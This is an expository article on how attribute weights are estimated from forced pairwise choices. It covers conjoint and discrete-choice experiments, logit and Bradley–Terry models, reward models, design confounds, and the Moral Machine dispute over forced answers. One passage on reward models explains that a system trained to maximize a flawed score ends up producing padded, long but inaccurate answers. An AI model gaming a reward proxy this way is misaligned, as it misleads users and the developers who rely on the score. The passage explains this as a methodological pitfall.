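# Misattributed attribute weights in values inferred from forced pairwise choices

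## How attribute weights are inferred from pairwise choices

In a forced pairwise choice, a person must pick one of two options. Researchers use long series of these choices to measure what people care about. Each option is a *profile*, a combination of features called *attributes* (such as a candidate's age or the length of a written answer), and each attribute takes one of several *levels* (45 or 60 years, short or long). A single pick gives little information, but from thousands of picks a statistician can compute an *attribute weight* for each attribute, a number that expresses how strongly the attribute affects choices. Political scientists use this method to weigh the traits of candidates, and transport planners use it to weigh travel time against fares. The Moral Machine, a well-known online experiment, used it to study whom people think a self-driving car should spare. AI developers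 use the same calculation to build programs that predict which of two answers people would prefer.

An attribute weight can be calculated correctly and still be mislabeled. Judges who keep picking the longer of two answers may like length, may like something that long answers tend to contain, or may have had no preference and picked one anyway.

### Conjoint and discrete-choice experiments

A *conjoint experiment* is a survey in which people judge profiles with varied attributes so that the researcher can estimate each attribute's influence. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) describes the usual forced-choice form, in which each respondent completes one or more tasks and picks one profile in each. The researcher draws the attribute levels at random from a distribution fixed in advance.

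The name "conjoint analysis" comes from "conjoint measurement", a branch of 1960s mathematical psychology. R. Duncan Luce, Amos Tversky and others worked out axioms for splitting a complex judgment into the contributions of separate factors. *Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea's later use in marketing, where Green and Rao published the founding paper in 1971. Companies adopted the method because customers could compare imaginary cars or hotels on paper before anyone built a prototype.

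A *discrete-choice experiment* looks much the same to the respondent but has a different origin. According to Louviere, Street and colleagues, Louviere and Woodworth proposed this type of study in 1983. Its theory derives from work that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Louviere, Flynn and Carson argue that traditional conjoint analysis is inconsistent with the economic theory of demand, and that many studies described as conjoint analysis are really discrete-choice experiments. Brauner (2026), in *From Prompts to Preferences*, treats "choice-based conjoint" and "discrete-choice experiment" as synonyms. The distinction matters little for forced pairs, because the data are two lists of levels and one choice under either name. There is a more serious dispute about the use of hypothetical questions. Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train (2019), in *Foundations of Stated Preference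 Elicitation*, report that economists remain divided over them, especially for goods that nobody buys or sells, while marketing researchers use choice-based conjoint widely.

Many political scientists took up the method only recently. In 2014, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto recast it as a randomized experiment with many treatments at once in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. In one of their studies, 311 Americans each chose between six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates who differed in eight attributes, including religion, income, age and military service. The possible values of these attributes combine into 186,624 candidates, and the respondents together saw at most 3,732 of them. That is too few to estimate the appeal of every combination, so analysts work attribute by attribute.

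### From scores to choice probabilities

The usual bridge from picks to weights is the *random utility model*. In this model a person picks the option with the higher score, and each score is the sum of a systematic part s and random noise e:

U(A) = s(A) + e(A)

U(B) = s(B) + e(B)

The systematic part is normally a weighted sum of the attributes, and the multipliers in that sum are the attribute weights.

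The noise has two interpretations. Thurstone and Luce treated choice itself as probabilistic, so the same person might choose differently tomorrow. The economist Daniel McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst doesn't know, as the Nobel Prize (2000) background paper on McFadden's work explains. On his reading, e includes anything that affects a choice but is missing from the analyst's list of attributes.

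Option A wins when U(A) is larger than U(B), which is to say when e(B) − e(A) is smaller than s(A) − s(B). Write d for that difference in systematic scores. The chance that A wins now depends only on d and on the shape of the noise. The standard assumption is that the two noise terms are independent draws from one extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). If e(A) happens to equal x, then A wins with probability exp(−exp(−(x + d))). To average over all values of x, multiply by the density exp(−x) × exp(−exp(−x)), integrate, and substitute t = exp(−x). The integral becomes

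∫ exp(−t × (1 + exp(−d))) dt, from t = 0 to infinity, = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

and so

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

This is the logit formula. Lecture slides from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, take a shorter route to it through a known property: the difference between two such extreme-value terms follows a logistic distribution. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives the leader 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%, where the spread of the noise sets the size of a "point". Turned around, the formula reads

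ln(P / (1 − P)) = s(A) − s(B),

so the log-odds of choosing A equal the score difference. An analyst who has shares and wants scores uses this second form.

According to *Logit* (2009), a chapter of *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, Luce derived the logit formula in 1959 from axioms about choice probabilities, without any noise terms. Marschak showed a year later that those axioms are consistent with people maximizing utility. Marley showed that extreme-value noise leads to the formula, and McFadden proved the converse in 1974.

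### Bradley–Terry and reward models

Statisticians use the same formula, called the *Bradley–Terry model*, to rank players from the results of their games. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 with a "playing strength" for each competitor, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952. In the model, a player of strength g(i) beats a player of strength g(j) with probability g(i) / (g(i) + g(j)). Dividing the numerator and denominator by g(i) and writing s for the logarithm of g gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)))), which is the logit formula for a pair.

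Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the model is also a logistic regression, the standard statistical tool for yes-or-no outcomes. In the plain version, each object has its own free score. If an analyst replaces the free scores with a weighted sum of attributes, the same regression estimates the attribute weights. The inputs are the differences between A's attributes and B's, the outcome is whether A won, and the coefficients are the weights.

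Put a neural network in place of the weighted sum, and the result is a *reward model*: a model, usually trained on pairwise comparisons, that scores an AI system's outputs by how much people would prefer them. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The developers then adjust the network to make the following loss as small as possible over all the pairs:

loss = −average of ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))))

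Here r is the network's score for an answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) identifies this as a binary logit, the model economists have fitted to travel and shopping choices since McFadden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose one answer wins a fraction p of many comparisons with another. The slope of the average loss with respect to the score difference is the predicted share of wins minus p, which is zero when the two are equal. Training therefore pushes score differences toward the log-odds in the data, as a conjoint analyst's regression does. Only score differences affect the predictions, so adding 100 to every answer's score changes none of them. Unlike that regression, the reward model has no visible list of attributes. Length may affect its scores even though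 no coefficient is labeled "length".

### Accuracy and length

Take a panel of judges who compare two answers to a question. Each answer is either accurate or inaccurate, and either long or short. The pairing is realistic: *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions labelers who may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful. Let accuracy have a weight of 2 and length a weight of 0.5. An accurate long answer then scores 2.5, an accurate short one 2, an inaccurate long one 0.5 and an inaccurate short one 0. The logit formula yields these shares:

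| First answer | Second answer | Score difference | First answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| accurate | inaccurate, same length | 2.0 | 88% |
| long | short, same accuracy | 0.5 | 62% |
| accurate and short | inaccurate and long | 1.5 | 82% |
| accurate and long | inaccurate and short | 2.5 | 92% |

An analyst has only the last column and has to infer the weights from it. The weight of accuracy is the log-odds of 88%, which is ln(0.88 / 0.12) = 1.99. The weight of length is the log-odds of 62%, which is ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49. Accuracy therefore counts about four times as much as length.

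The two weights were calculated from the other two shares, so the 82% share can be used to test whether the effects of accuracy and length add. If they do, the log-odds of choosing an accurate short answer over an inaccurate long one should be 1.99 − 0.49 = 1.50. The observed value is ln(0.82 / 0.18) = 1.52, and the difference is due to rounding. If the share had been 70%, no pair of weights could have fitted all three results, and the analyst would have had to look for an interaction between the attributes.

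Real shares also have sampling error. If the 62% comes from 100 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for the weight of length runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. With 10,000 comparisons, it narrows to between 0.45 and 0.53. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the log-odds, but no evidence that the judges were responding to length.

### The average marginal component effect

Anyone who fits a logit gets trustworthy weights only if people choose roughly as the model describes. Hainmueller and colleagues wanted a measure free of that condition. They began with the *estimand*, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, and kept it apart from the method of estimating it. Their estimand is the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE): the average change in a profile's chance of being chosen when one attribute switches level and the others vary as designed. "The others" include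 every attribute of the rival profile. For length, the definition reads

AMCE(long against short) = average over all other attributes of [P(chosen, if long) − P(chosen, if short)].

No respondent judges the same profile in both versions under identical conditions, so researchers cannot observe the difference inside the brackets directly. But Molitor and colleagues show that if the researcher randomizes all attributes independently, the average difference equals the share of long profiles that respondents chose minus the share of short profiles that they chose.

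If every level in the accuracy-and-length example is equally likely, accurate answers win 68.8% of their comparisons and inaccurate ones win 31.2%, so the AMCE of accuracy is 37.6 percentage points. Long answers win 54.4% and short ones 45.6%, so the AMCE of length is 8.8 points. These figures depend on both the judges' preferences and the study design. If nine answers in ten were accurate and the judges' preferences stayed the same, more pairs would tie on accuracy, length would decide more comparisons, and its AMCE would rise to 11 points.

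The AMCE is valid even for people who do not weigh and add attributes; Hainmueller and colleagues explicitly allow for respondents who follow rules of thumb. If judges always prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one, use length only to break ties, and toss a coin between identical answers, then with equally likely levels the AMCE is 50 points for accuracy and 25 for length. Both figures are correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that length matters half as much as accuracy to any of these judges, because none of them would give up accuracy for any amount of length.

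### Four assumptions and the misattributed weight

To get from "long answers win 62% of the time" to "judges give length a weight of 0.5", the analyst needs four assumptions.

1. The attributes vary separately. The table above has pairs that differ only in accuracy and pairs that differ only in length. Where long answers are nearly always the accurate ones, the attributes are *confounded*, and the picks cannot show which of them did the work.
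2. Every respondent has a decisive preference in every pair. A judge who finds two answers equally good, or cannot settle between strong reasons on each side, must still press a button, and the analyst counts the press as a preference.
3. Errors are simple. The noise has the same spread for everyone, is independent from one pair to the next, and has nothing to do with the attributes. A judge who favours the left-hand answer when tired, or who never reads to the end of a long one, breaks this assumption.
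4. One set of weights fits everyone. When judges differ, the regression still returns a single set. Rawat warns that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", because the result also depends on whom the developers sampled and on how the loss function combines their answers.

Analysts who report average marginal component effects (AMCEs) do not need the logit model's assumptions about noise. They still need the attributes to vary independently, and Hainmueller and colleagues add that a respondent's choice must not depend on earlier pairs or on which profile appears on the left.

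For reward models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists slightly different assumptions: transitive preferences, a single scalar reward, probabilities that depend only on reward differences, and no annotator effects. It acknowledges that practice often violates them. Placing all options on a single scale is a drastic simplification. Ten options form 45 pairs, each with its own choice probability, and the Bradley–Terry model must reproduce all 45 from nine free numbers. As Fang and colleagues note, it fails for cyclic preferences, because no set of scores can place A above B, B above C, and C above A.

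A *misattributed weight* is a weight credited to an attribute when something other than a preference about that attribute produced it. It arises when one of the four assumptions fails and the analyst fits the model anyway. The regression output looks no different. For example, a length weight of 0.5 has the same standard error whether the judges enjoyed long answers, took length as a sign of care, or broke ties by clicking on the larger block of text.

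### Predicting choices and describing values

A model with misattributed weights may predict choices very well. Suppose that every pair in a dataset sets an accurate long answer against an inaccurate short one, and the accurate long answer wins 92% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.5. Weights of 2 for accuracy and 0.5 for length fit these data perfectly, but so do weights of 0 and 2.5, which describe judges who care about length alone. More pairs of the same kind cannot distinguish between these two sets of weights. Pairs that set an accurate short answer against an inaccurate long one can, because the first set gives the accurate answer an 82% chance of winning and the second gives it 8%.

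McFadden encountered a version of this problem in one of the method's most celebrated successes. In the early 1970s, his team surveyed travellers around San Francisco and forecast that BART, a rail system then under construction, would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. But McFadden wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been "right for the wrong reasons". Although its forecast of the total was accurate, it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses once the trains were running. A planner who used the same model to decide how much parking to build at the stations would have built too little.

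McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, remarked that analysts can use, or misuse, the logit without any theory of choice. Used that way, its scores summarize a dataset. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) makes this precise for Bradley–Terry scores. If preferred and rejected responses are independent, a response's score recovers the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Long answers that are more common among winners than losers therefore get a high score, regardless of why they won.

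How much a misattributed weight matters depends on how the reward model is used. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. A developer who only wants to rank more answers from the same source can tolerate a misattributed weight, because accuracy and length will occur together as they did in the original pairs. The error is not tolerable for someone who reports that people value length, or for a developer who trains a system to maximize the score. Padding an answer is easier than making it accurate, so the trained system will soon produce the long, inaccurate answers that the original pairs lacked.

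## Designing pairs so that attributes can be told apart

The researcher has to decide which attributes the profiles will show and how to combine their levels before collecting answers. Mistakes in these decisions are hard to fix afterward. They may confound attributes with each other, or lead respondents to guess a missing attribute from the ones they see.

### Attributes that vary together

When every pair sets an accurate long answer against an inaccurate short one, the choices reveal only the sum of the two weights. If the accurate long answer wins 88% of the time, that sum is 2. The three splits below fit equally well and differ only in what they predict for a kind of pair that the judges never saw:

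| Accuracy weight | Length weight | Accurate long beats inaccurate short | Accurate short beats inaccurate long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

These splits fit the data equally well, but software usually returns one of them anyway. Many regression programs drop one of the two attributes and assign all 2 points to the other. Ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, gives weights close to (1, 1), because 1² + 1² is smaller than 2² + 0². Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) mention ridge regression in *ConjointNet* as a way to get more precise weights from correlated attributes, such as cars' engine capacity and fuel consumption. Under perfect confounding, however, the even split comes from the penalty, so judges who care only about accuracy would get the same (1, 1) as judges who care about both attributes.

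Hainmueller and colleagues found this problem in a prominent experiment on immigration. Brader, Valentino and Suhay (2008) varied an immigrant's ethnicity in a news story by changing his face, name and country of origin together. Readers reacted to all three at once, so the results cannot show which of them mattered.

Partial overlap is harder to notice. Let the judges care only about accuracy, with a weight of 2. Every pair differs in both attributes, the longer answer is the accurate one in 80% of pairs, and the analyst leaves accuracy out of the model. The longer answer wins 88% of the pairs in which it is accurate and 12% of the rest, which gives

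0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.73.

The log-odds of this share are about 0.99, so length receives a weight of 0.99 that no judge holds.

The error disappears once the analyst includes accuracy. The accurate answer wins 88% of the time whether it is longer or shorter, so the accuracy and length weights have both a sum and a difference of 2, which makes the accuracy weight 2 and the length weight 0. But this calculation relies on pairs in which the accurate answer is shorter, and these become rarer as the overlap increases. The last column below gives the number of pairs needed to estimate the length weight as precisely as 1,000 pairs from a balanced design would.

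| Pairs in which the longer answer is accurate | Longer answer wins | Length weight if the model omits accuracy | Pairs needed if it includes accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 73% | 0.99 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 80% | 1.42 | 2,800 |
| 99% | 87% | 1.93 | 25,000 |
| 100% | 88% | 2.00 | no number is enough |

### Random combinations

The simplest protection is to draw each attribute's level independently, so that accuracy and length coincide only by chance. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend this as the default. It scales well to many attributes. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (Goplerud, Imai and Pashley, 2022) reanalyzes an immigration experiment in which nine attributes combine into more than 1.4 million profiles. Each attribute's average effect can still be estimated, even though 1,407 Americans judged only five pairs each.

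Randomization wastes some questions. With two attributes of two levels each, a quarter of random pairs match on both and provide no information about either weight. Small samples can also be unbalanced by chance. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest checking for this by testing whether the attributes respondents saw predict the respondents' own characteristics.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the well-known Moral Machine dataset did not follow a fully randomized design. Their neural network predicted 79% of the choices in the dataset correctly, against 72% for a conventional conjoint model. Better prediction is useful, but a flexible model has no more data than a simple one on pairs that nobody judged.

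### Fractional designs and interactions

Researchers in health economics usually select the combinations deliberately. A *fractional design* uses a chosen subset of the possible combinations. *Preferences of healthcare providers regarding future follow-up care*, a study of cancer care, cut 256 possible scenarios to 18 choices. A good fraction gives more information per question than random draws do, but it makes some effects indistinguishable from others.

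To see how, add a third attribute to the example: the tone of the answer, friendly or formal. There are now eight combinations, and a researcher who wants only four of them might keep these:

| Accuracy | Length | Tone | Score that judges give |
|---|---|---|---|
| accurate | long | friendly | 2.5 |
| accurate | short | formal | 2.0 |
| inaccurate | long | formal | −0.5 |
| inaccurate | short | friendly | 0 |

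Each level appears twice and no two attributes are correlated, but this design can still produce a misattributed weight. The judges behind these scores do not care about friendliness. For them, length raises the score of an accurate answer by 0.5 and lowers the score of an inaccurate one by 0.5. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another. An analyst who fits one weight per attribute gets 2.5 for accuracy, 0 for length and 0.5 for friendliness. These weights reproduce every score difference exactly, so no test of fit can show that the weight on friendliness is misattributed. The error arises because the four answers are friendly exactly when they are both accurate and long or neither.

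Designers grade fractions by their *resolution*. According to *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, a resolution 3 design mixes main effects (the separate effect of each attribute) with two-way interactions, as happened to tone. In a resolution 4 design, main effects are free of two-way interactions, but those interactions are still mixed with one another. A resolution 5 design separates those too. A larger fraction can separate effects further. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features* tested six changes to the design of feedback reports, using 32 of the 64 possible combinations. Each main effect was mixed only with an interaction among the other five changes. The researchers assumed that interactions among four or more changes were negligible, which is much safer than assuming that no two attributes interact.

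Many studies use the riskier kind of design, which covers main effects only. *The use of discrete choice experiments to inform health workforce policy*, a systematic review, classified 24 of 27 designs this way. It notes that such designs could miss, for example, that a health worker may value free transport more in a rural post than in a city. Studies leave interactions out because estimating them takes more choice tasks. *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments*, another review, repeats advice to choose designs that estimate main effects and two-way interactions independently. With such a design, ignoring an interaction in the analysis distorts the main weights less.

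Design software often ranks candidate designs by their *D-efficiency*, which Brauner describes as the precision of the estimated weights relative to a benchmark design with uncorrelated attributes. This measure depends on the model assumed. For a model with three separate weights and no interactions, the four answers above are an efficient set, but they would yield a precise estimate of a preference for friendliness that does not exist. Under full randomization, all eight combinations appear, so tone no longer coincides with the interaction.

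### Implausible combinations

Random draws produce some odd profiles, such as a research scientist who never went to school. In their immigration experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues allowed four highly skilled professions only for immigrants with some college education, and escaping persecution as a reason for applying only for immigrants from certain countries. Such exclusions keep the profiles believable but bring back part of the confounding that randomization removed, because educated immigrants become more likely to be scientists.

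Suppose half of the immigrant profiles have a college education and half have no schooling. Those without schooling are split evenly between janitors and waiters, and the educated are split evenly between janitors, waiters and scientists. If respondents ignore education and pick scientists 70% of the time and everyone else 46% of the time, educated immigrants win (46 + 46 + 70) / 3 = 54% of their comparisons and uneducated ones win 46%. The 8-point difference is due to profession, but a simple comparison of the two shares would attribute it to education.

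The analyst can correct for this by calculating the effect of education separately among janitors and among waiters, which gives zero both times, and averaging the results. Hainmueller and colleagues prove that this procedure is unbiased and show how to run it as a regression with interaction terms. It also narrows the estimand to professions open to both education groups, so the experiment no longer measures how schooling affects a scientist's chances.

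For that reason they would exclude a combination only when it is close to meaningless. A woman who works in construction, or a French immigrant who once entered the country without authorization, is unusual but possible, and such profiles separate attributes that normally go together. A milder option is to show odd combinations less often instead of never. To check whether strange profiles put people off, Hainmueller and colleagues compared respondents who had seen few, some or many of them, and found similar attribute effects in all three groups.

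### Attributes that respondents infer

Judges can still infer other attributes from the ones a researcher randomizes. A judge who cannot check the facts in an answer may take length as a sign of accuracy, even if the researcher assigned length at random.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a question *information equivalent* if they lead respondents to the same beliefs about everything except the attribute under study. They expect this condition to fail often, because sensible people use what they know about the world. If democracies tend to be rich, a respondent who learns that a country is a democracy should raise their estimate of its wealth.

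They tested this on 3,080 Americans with a scenario about an unnamed country that is developing nuclear weapons. They randomized whether the text described the country as a democracy, and asked respondents whether they would support using military force against it. Respondents also answered placebo questions about ten background features, including the country's region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. Most of these questions were about the country as it had been ten years earlier, so that respondents would not treat the features as results of its present form of government. If the two descriptions had been information equivalent, both groups would have given the same answers to the placebo questions on average. With the basic version of the scenario, their answers differed on all ten features.

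Dafoe and colleagues then compared three remedies. Asking people to think about the situation in the abstract made little difference. Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the gaps on those features and closely related ones, but left large gaps on region, wealth, religion, race and oil. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance determined the form of government. A gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president survived, and in the other the president died and the army took power. Readers of this story had less reason to connect democracy with the country's other features, and most of the gaps shrank.

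In every version, respondents supported the use of force less when the target was a democracy, and the effect was slightly larger in the assassination story than in the others. The features respondents inferred therefore did not overturn the main finding in this case, although the basic version alone could not have shown that. The assassination story measures the effect of democracy only in countries where a single assassination could end it, and the effect may be different in a stable democracy such as Belgium. It is also hard to imagine a story in which chance assigns an attribute such as race.

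### Measuring the inference

A more recent method measures people's inferences instead of trying to prevent them. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues, 2026) applied it to imaginary candidates for mayor, who varied in race, gender, age, occupation and political experience. Many American cities leave party labels off the ballot in mayoral elections, so voters may guess a candidate's party from the rest of the profile, and a weight on race could really be a weight on party.

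Aklin and colleagues recruited about 4,500 people online in the fall of 2025 and divided them at random into three groups. The first group chose between candidate profiles that included a randomly assigned party. The second saw profiles without a party and guessed whether each candidate was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. The third chose between profiles without a party.

The first two groups together can be used to split the effect of race in two. The *indirect effect* is the part that comes from beliefs about party. It is the change in a candidate's chance of being chosen when race stays fixed and the mix of parties shifts from the one people guess for white candidates to the one they guess for Black candidates. Respondents took 70% of Black candidates and 30% of white candidates to be Democrats. If a Democratic label raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by, say, 30 points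 regardless of race, the indirect effect would be (0.70 − 0.30) × 30 = 12 points. The *direct effect* is the change in that chance when race changes and the mix of guessed parties stays the same.

Most of the effect of race was indirect. Democratic respondents favored nonwhite candidates and Republican respondents penalized them, largely because both groups assumed that such candidates were Democrats. The direct effects were much smaller, though some were statistically significant. Gender and occupation also affected choices partly through assumed party: respondents thought 57% of women, 45% of men and 75% of educators were Democrats. But respondents of both parties valued political experience almost entirely for its own sake.

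The result for experience is a reason for caution about a simpler method, in which researchers run the study with and without party labels and treat the change in an attribute's effect as the part due to inference. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, developed designs of this kind, which need weaker assumptions. But an attribute's effect can change even if nobody infers party from it. Suppose that, without labels, people guess that 80% of candidates are Democrats, whether or not the candidates have experience, and that experience adds 20 points to a Democrat's chances and nothing to anyone else's. Its effect is then 16 points without labels, but 10 points when half of the candidates are labeled as Democrats. Aklin and colleagues had used such differences, from an earlier study by Kirkland and Coppock, to predict indirect effects. The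 data clearly supported their three preregistered predictions about race and gender, but not the two about experience or the one about occupation.

The new method assumes that people who link race with party otherwise have the same tastes as people with the same recorded characteristics who don't. It also assumes that reading a party label has the same effect as guessing the party. The third group provides a partial test, because the calculation from the first two groups should reproduce its choices, but the match was imperfect. Among Democratic respondents, the calculation overstated the total effect of race and probably the indirect effect too. Correcting for these discrepancies shrank the indirect effects of race and occupation, but they mostly remained significant, so the direction of the finding looks more secure than its size.

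### The cost of adding the missing attribute

Stating the candidate's party in every profile means that respondents don't have to guess it from race. The weight on race then measures the effect of race among candidates whose party is known, so someone who uses it to predict an election without party labels will underestimate how much race matters there. Aklin and colleagues describe this as misattribution, along with the error of attributing party's effect to race when profiles omit the label. The right design depends on whether the estimand is the taste for an attribute in itself or the total effect of learning about it, including what respondents infer from it.

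Respondents may still guess at other attributes after one is specified. Dafoe and colleagues repeated a study in which Americans judged welfare applicants with typically Black or white names. When the profile included an assessment of the applicant as a worker, the names had less influence on beliefs about work history and criminal record. Respondents still drew different conclusions about the applicant's childhood poverty and chances of having another child. An added detail can even strengthen an unwanted inference. If the text places the nuclear scenario in the Middle East, the word "democracy" is stronger evidence of a country's religion than it is in the world at large.

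The number of attributes in a profile also has to be limited, because each extra one makes implausible combinations more likely and gives respondents more to read. Brauner's survey platform allows at most six attributes to avoid tiring respondents, while Hainmueller and colleagues cite consumer research in which most people's decisions got worse only beyond ten. The limit probably depends on the subject and how well respondents know it.

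### Checks before fielding

Researchers can find most of these faults before collecting responses by generating the complete list of pairs and calculating, for every two attributes, the correlation between their A-minus-B differences. Checking only the attribute levels across individual answers can miss confounding. For example, if accurate long answers are paired only with inaccurate short ones, and accurate short and inaccurate long answers are each paired only with their own kind, accuracy and length can be uncorrelated across answers but perfectly confounded across pairs. *Willingness to provide informal care to older adults in Germany* checked all 54 of its pairs for plausibility, made sure that no attributes were correlated within any version of the questionnaire, and confirmed that the design could estimate all main effects and two-way interactions.

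The researcher can go further by simulating judges with known weights, having them answer the planned pairs, and fitting the planned model to their answers. Some of the simulated judges should have interactions that the model leaves out. With the four answers in the tone example, the model would estimate a weight of 0.5 on friendliness for judges who are indifferent to tone, and the researcher would know to use more combinations.

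Simulated judges don't infer features that a profile leaves out, so the last check needs people. Dafoe and colleagues advise researchers to list the background features that accompany each attribute in the real world and to ask about them in placebo questions. A small pilot can do this as Aklin and colleagues did, by showing people profiles that omit a feature and asking for their best guess about it. If the guesses change with the level of an attribute, that attribute's weight will include the effect of the inferred feature. The researcher can then show the feature in the profiles, add a group to the main study that guesses it, or claim less about what the weight means.

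## Whether respondents may decline to choose

Researchers who run conjoint experiments usually accept only "A" or "B" as an answer, even from respondents who think the difference between the two profiles shouldn't matter or who want neither. The best-documented dispute over this practice concerns the Moral Machine, an online experiment on self-driving cars.

### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported almost 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to their website saw a car with failed brakes that would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. They clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five characters, such as a baby, a doctor, a homeless person or a pet.

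A session consisted of 13 scenes. One was entirely random. The other 12 focused on six attributes, with two scenes for each: species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness and social status. Every scene also varied three more attributes at random: which group the car would spare if it did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. From the clicks, Awad and colleagues calculated an AMCE for each of the nine attributes. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the results:

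| Visitors tended to spare | AMCE (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| humans over pets | 58 |
| more lives over fewer | 51 |
| the young over the old | 49 |
| people crossing legally over jaywalkers | 35 |
| people of high status over people of low status | 35 |
| the fit over the unfit | 16 |
| women over men | 12 |
| pedestrians over passengers | 10 |
| whoever is safe if the car stays on course | 6 |

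Awad and colleagues proposed the top three as building blocks for machine ethics, though they did not urge governments to adopt the results wholesale. They noted that the official German ethics rules for automated driving prohibit distinctions by personal features such as age, and warned that regulators who gave children no special status would face a strong backlash when a car sacrificed some. That warning depends on reading the 49 points as a public demand, but visitors had no way to answer that age shouldn't matter.

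### Adding an "equal" answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the lack of a third option had produced some of these preferences. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars, with one question for each attribute except species. They randomly assigned 1,129 people to a forced version with two answers, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other 1,223 could also choose a third answer, in this example that the car should treat the lives of men and women equally.

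In the forced group, 87.7% chose to save women. In the group that could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did so.

The third answer was the only one that did not mention killing, which may have made it more attractive. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study with 843 Americans, in which the third answer was to decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering, for example, whether the person was a man or a woman. Large majorities still chose to ignore gender, fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%).

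| Question | Forced group | Chose equal treatment, main study | Chose to ignore the attribute, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| women or men | 87.7% saved women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| children or the elderly | 96.1% saved children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| more lives or fewer | 99.6% saved more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The number of lives was an exception in both studies, as most people wanted the car to save more lives even when they could choose equal treatment. Lawfulness was also an exception in the second study, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 993 Americans decided which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's choices depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives and whether the car had to swerve, while the other's also depended on age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of respondents.

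An analyst who had only the forced answers about gender would calculate a logit weight of ln(0.877 / 0.123) = 1.96, nearly as large as the weight of accuracy in the accuracy-and-length example. But because respondents were assigned at random, about 98% of the forced group would probably also have chosen equal treatment if they could. If so, only about 2.1% of the group would have chosen anything else, and at least 85.6 of the 87.7 percentage points came from people who would have chosen equal treatment.

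Once equal treatment was unavailable, these people heavily favored saving women. If they had chosen at random, women would have been picked between 49% and 51% of the time. Their answers therefore do not cancel out in a large sample.

Researchers need to include the third answer in the analysis as well as offer it to respondents. When Bigman and Gray allowed equal treatment, 22.2% of respondents saved children and 0.5% saved the elderly. Of those who took a side, 98% chose children, slightly more than in the forced group. A logit fitted only to these respondents would give age a larger weight than one fitted to the forced group, although more than three-quarters of the sample had said that age should make no difference.

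### The reply from the Moral Machine team

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues conceded that visitors could not explicitly ask for equal treatment, but pointed out that every scene varied at least two attributes. A visitor who thought age irrelevant could have decided on another basis, such as by always keeping the car on course. If millions had done this, age would have had the smallest AMCE.

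This argument is strong for age. Someone who ignores age contributes zero to its AMCE, and someone who always saves the younger group contributes 100 points. If 77% of visitors to the Moral Machine had ignored age, the AMCE could not have exceeded 23 points, and if 61% had, it could not have exceeded 39, but it was 49. Visitors therefore did not behave like a population in which most people ignore age. The argument is much weaker for gender, because an AMCE of 12 points is compatible with up to 88% of visitors ignoring gender.

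It also takes some effort to ignore an attribute that a scene shows prominently. A visitor who considered age, the car's course and the legality of the crossing all irrelevant would have had to choose at random. Bigman and Gray's forced group had even less opportunity to ignore an attribute, because each question mentioned only one.

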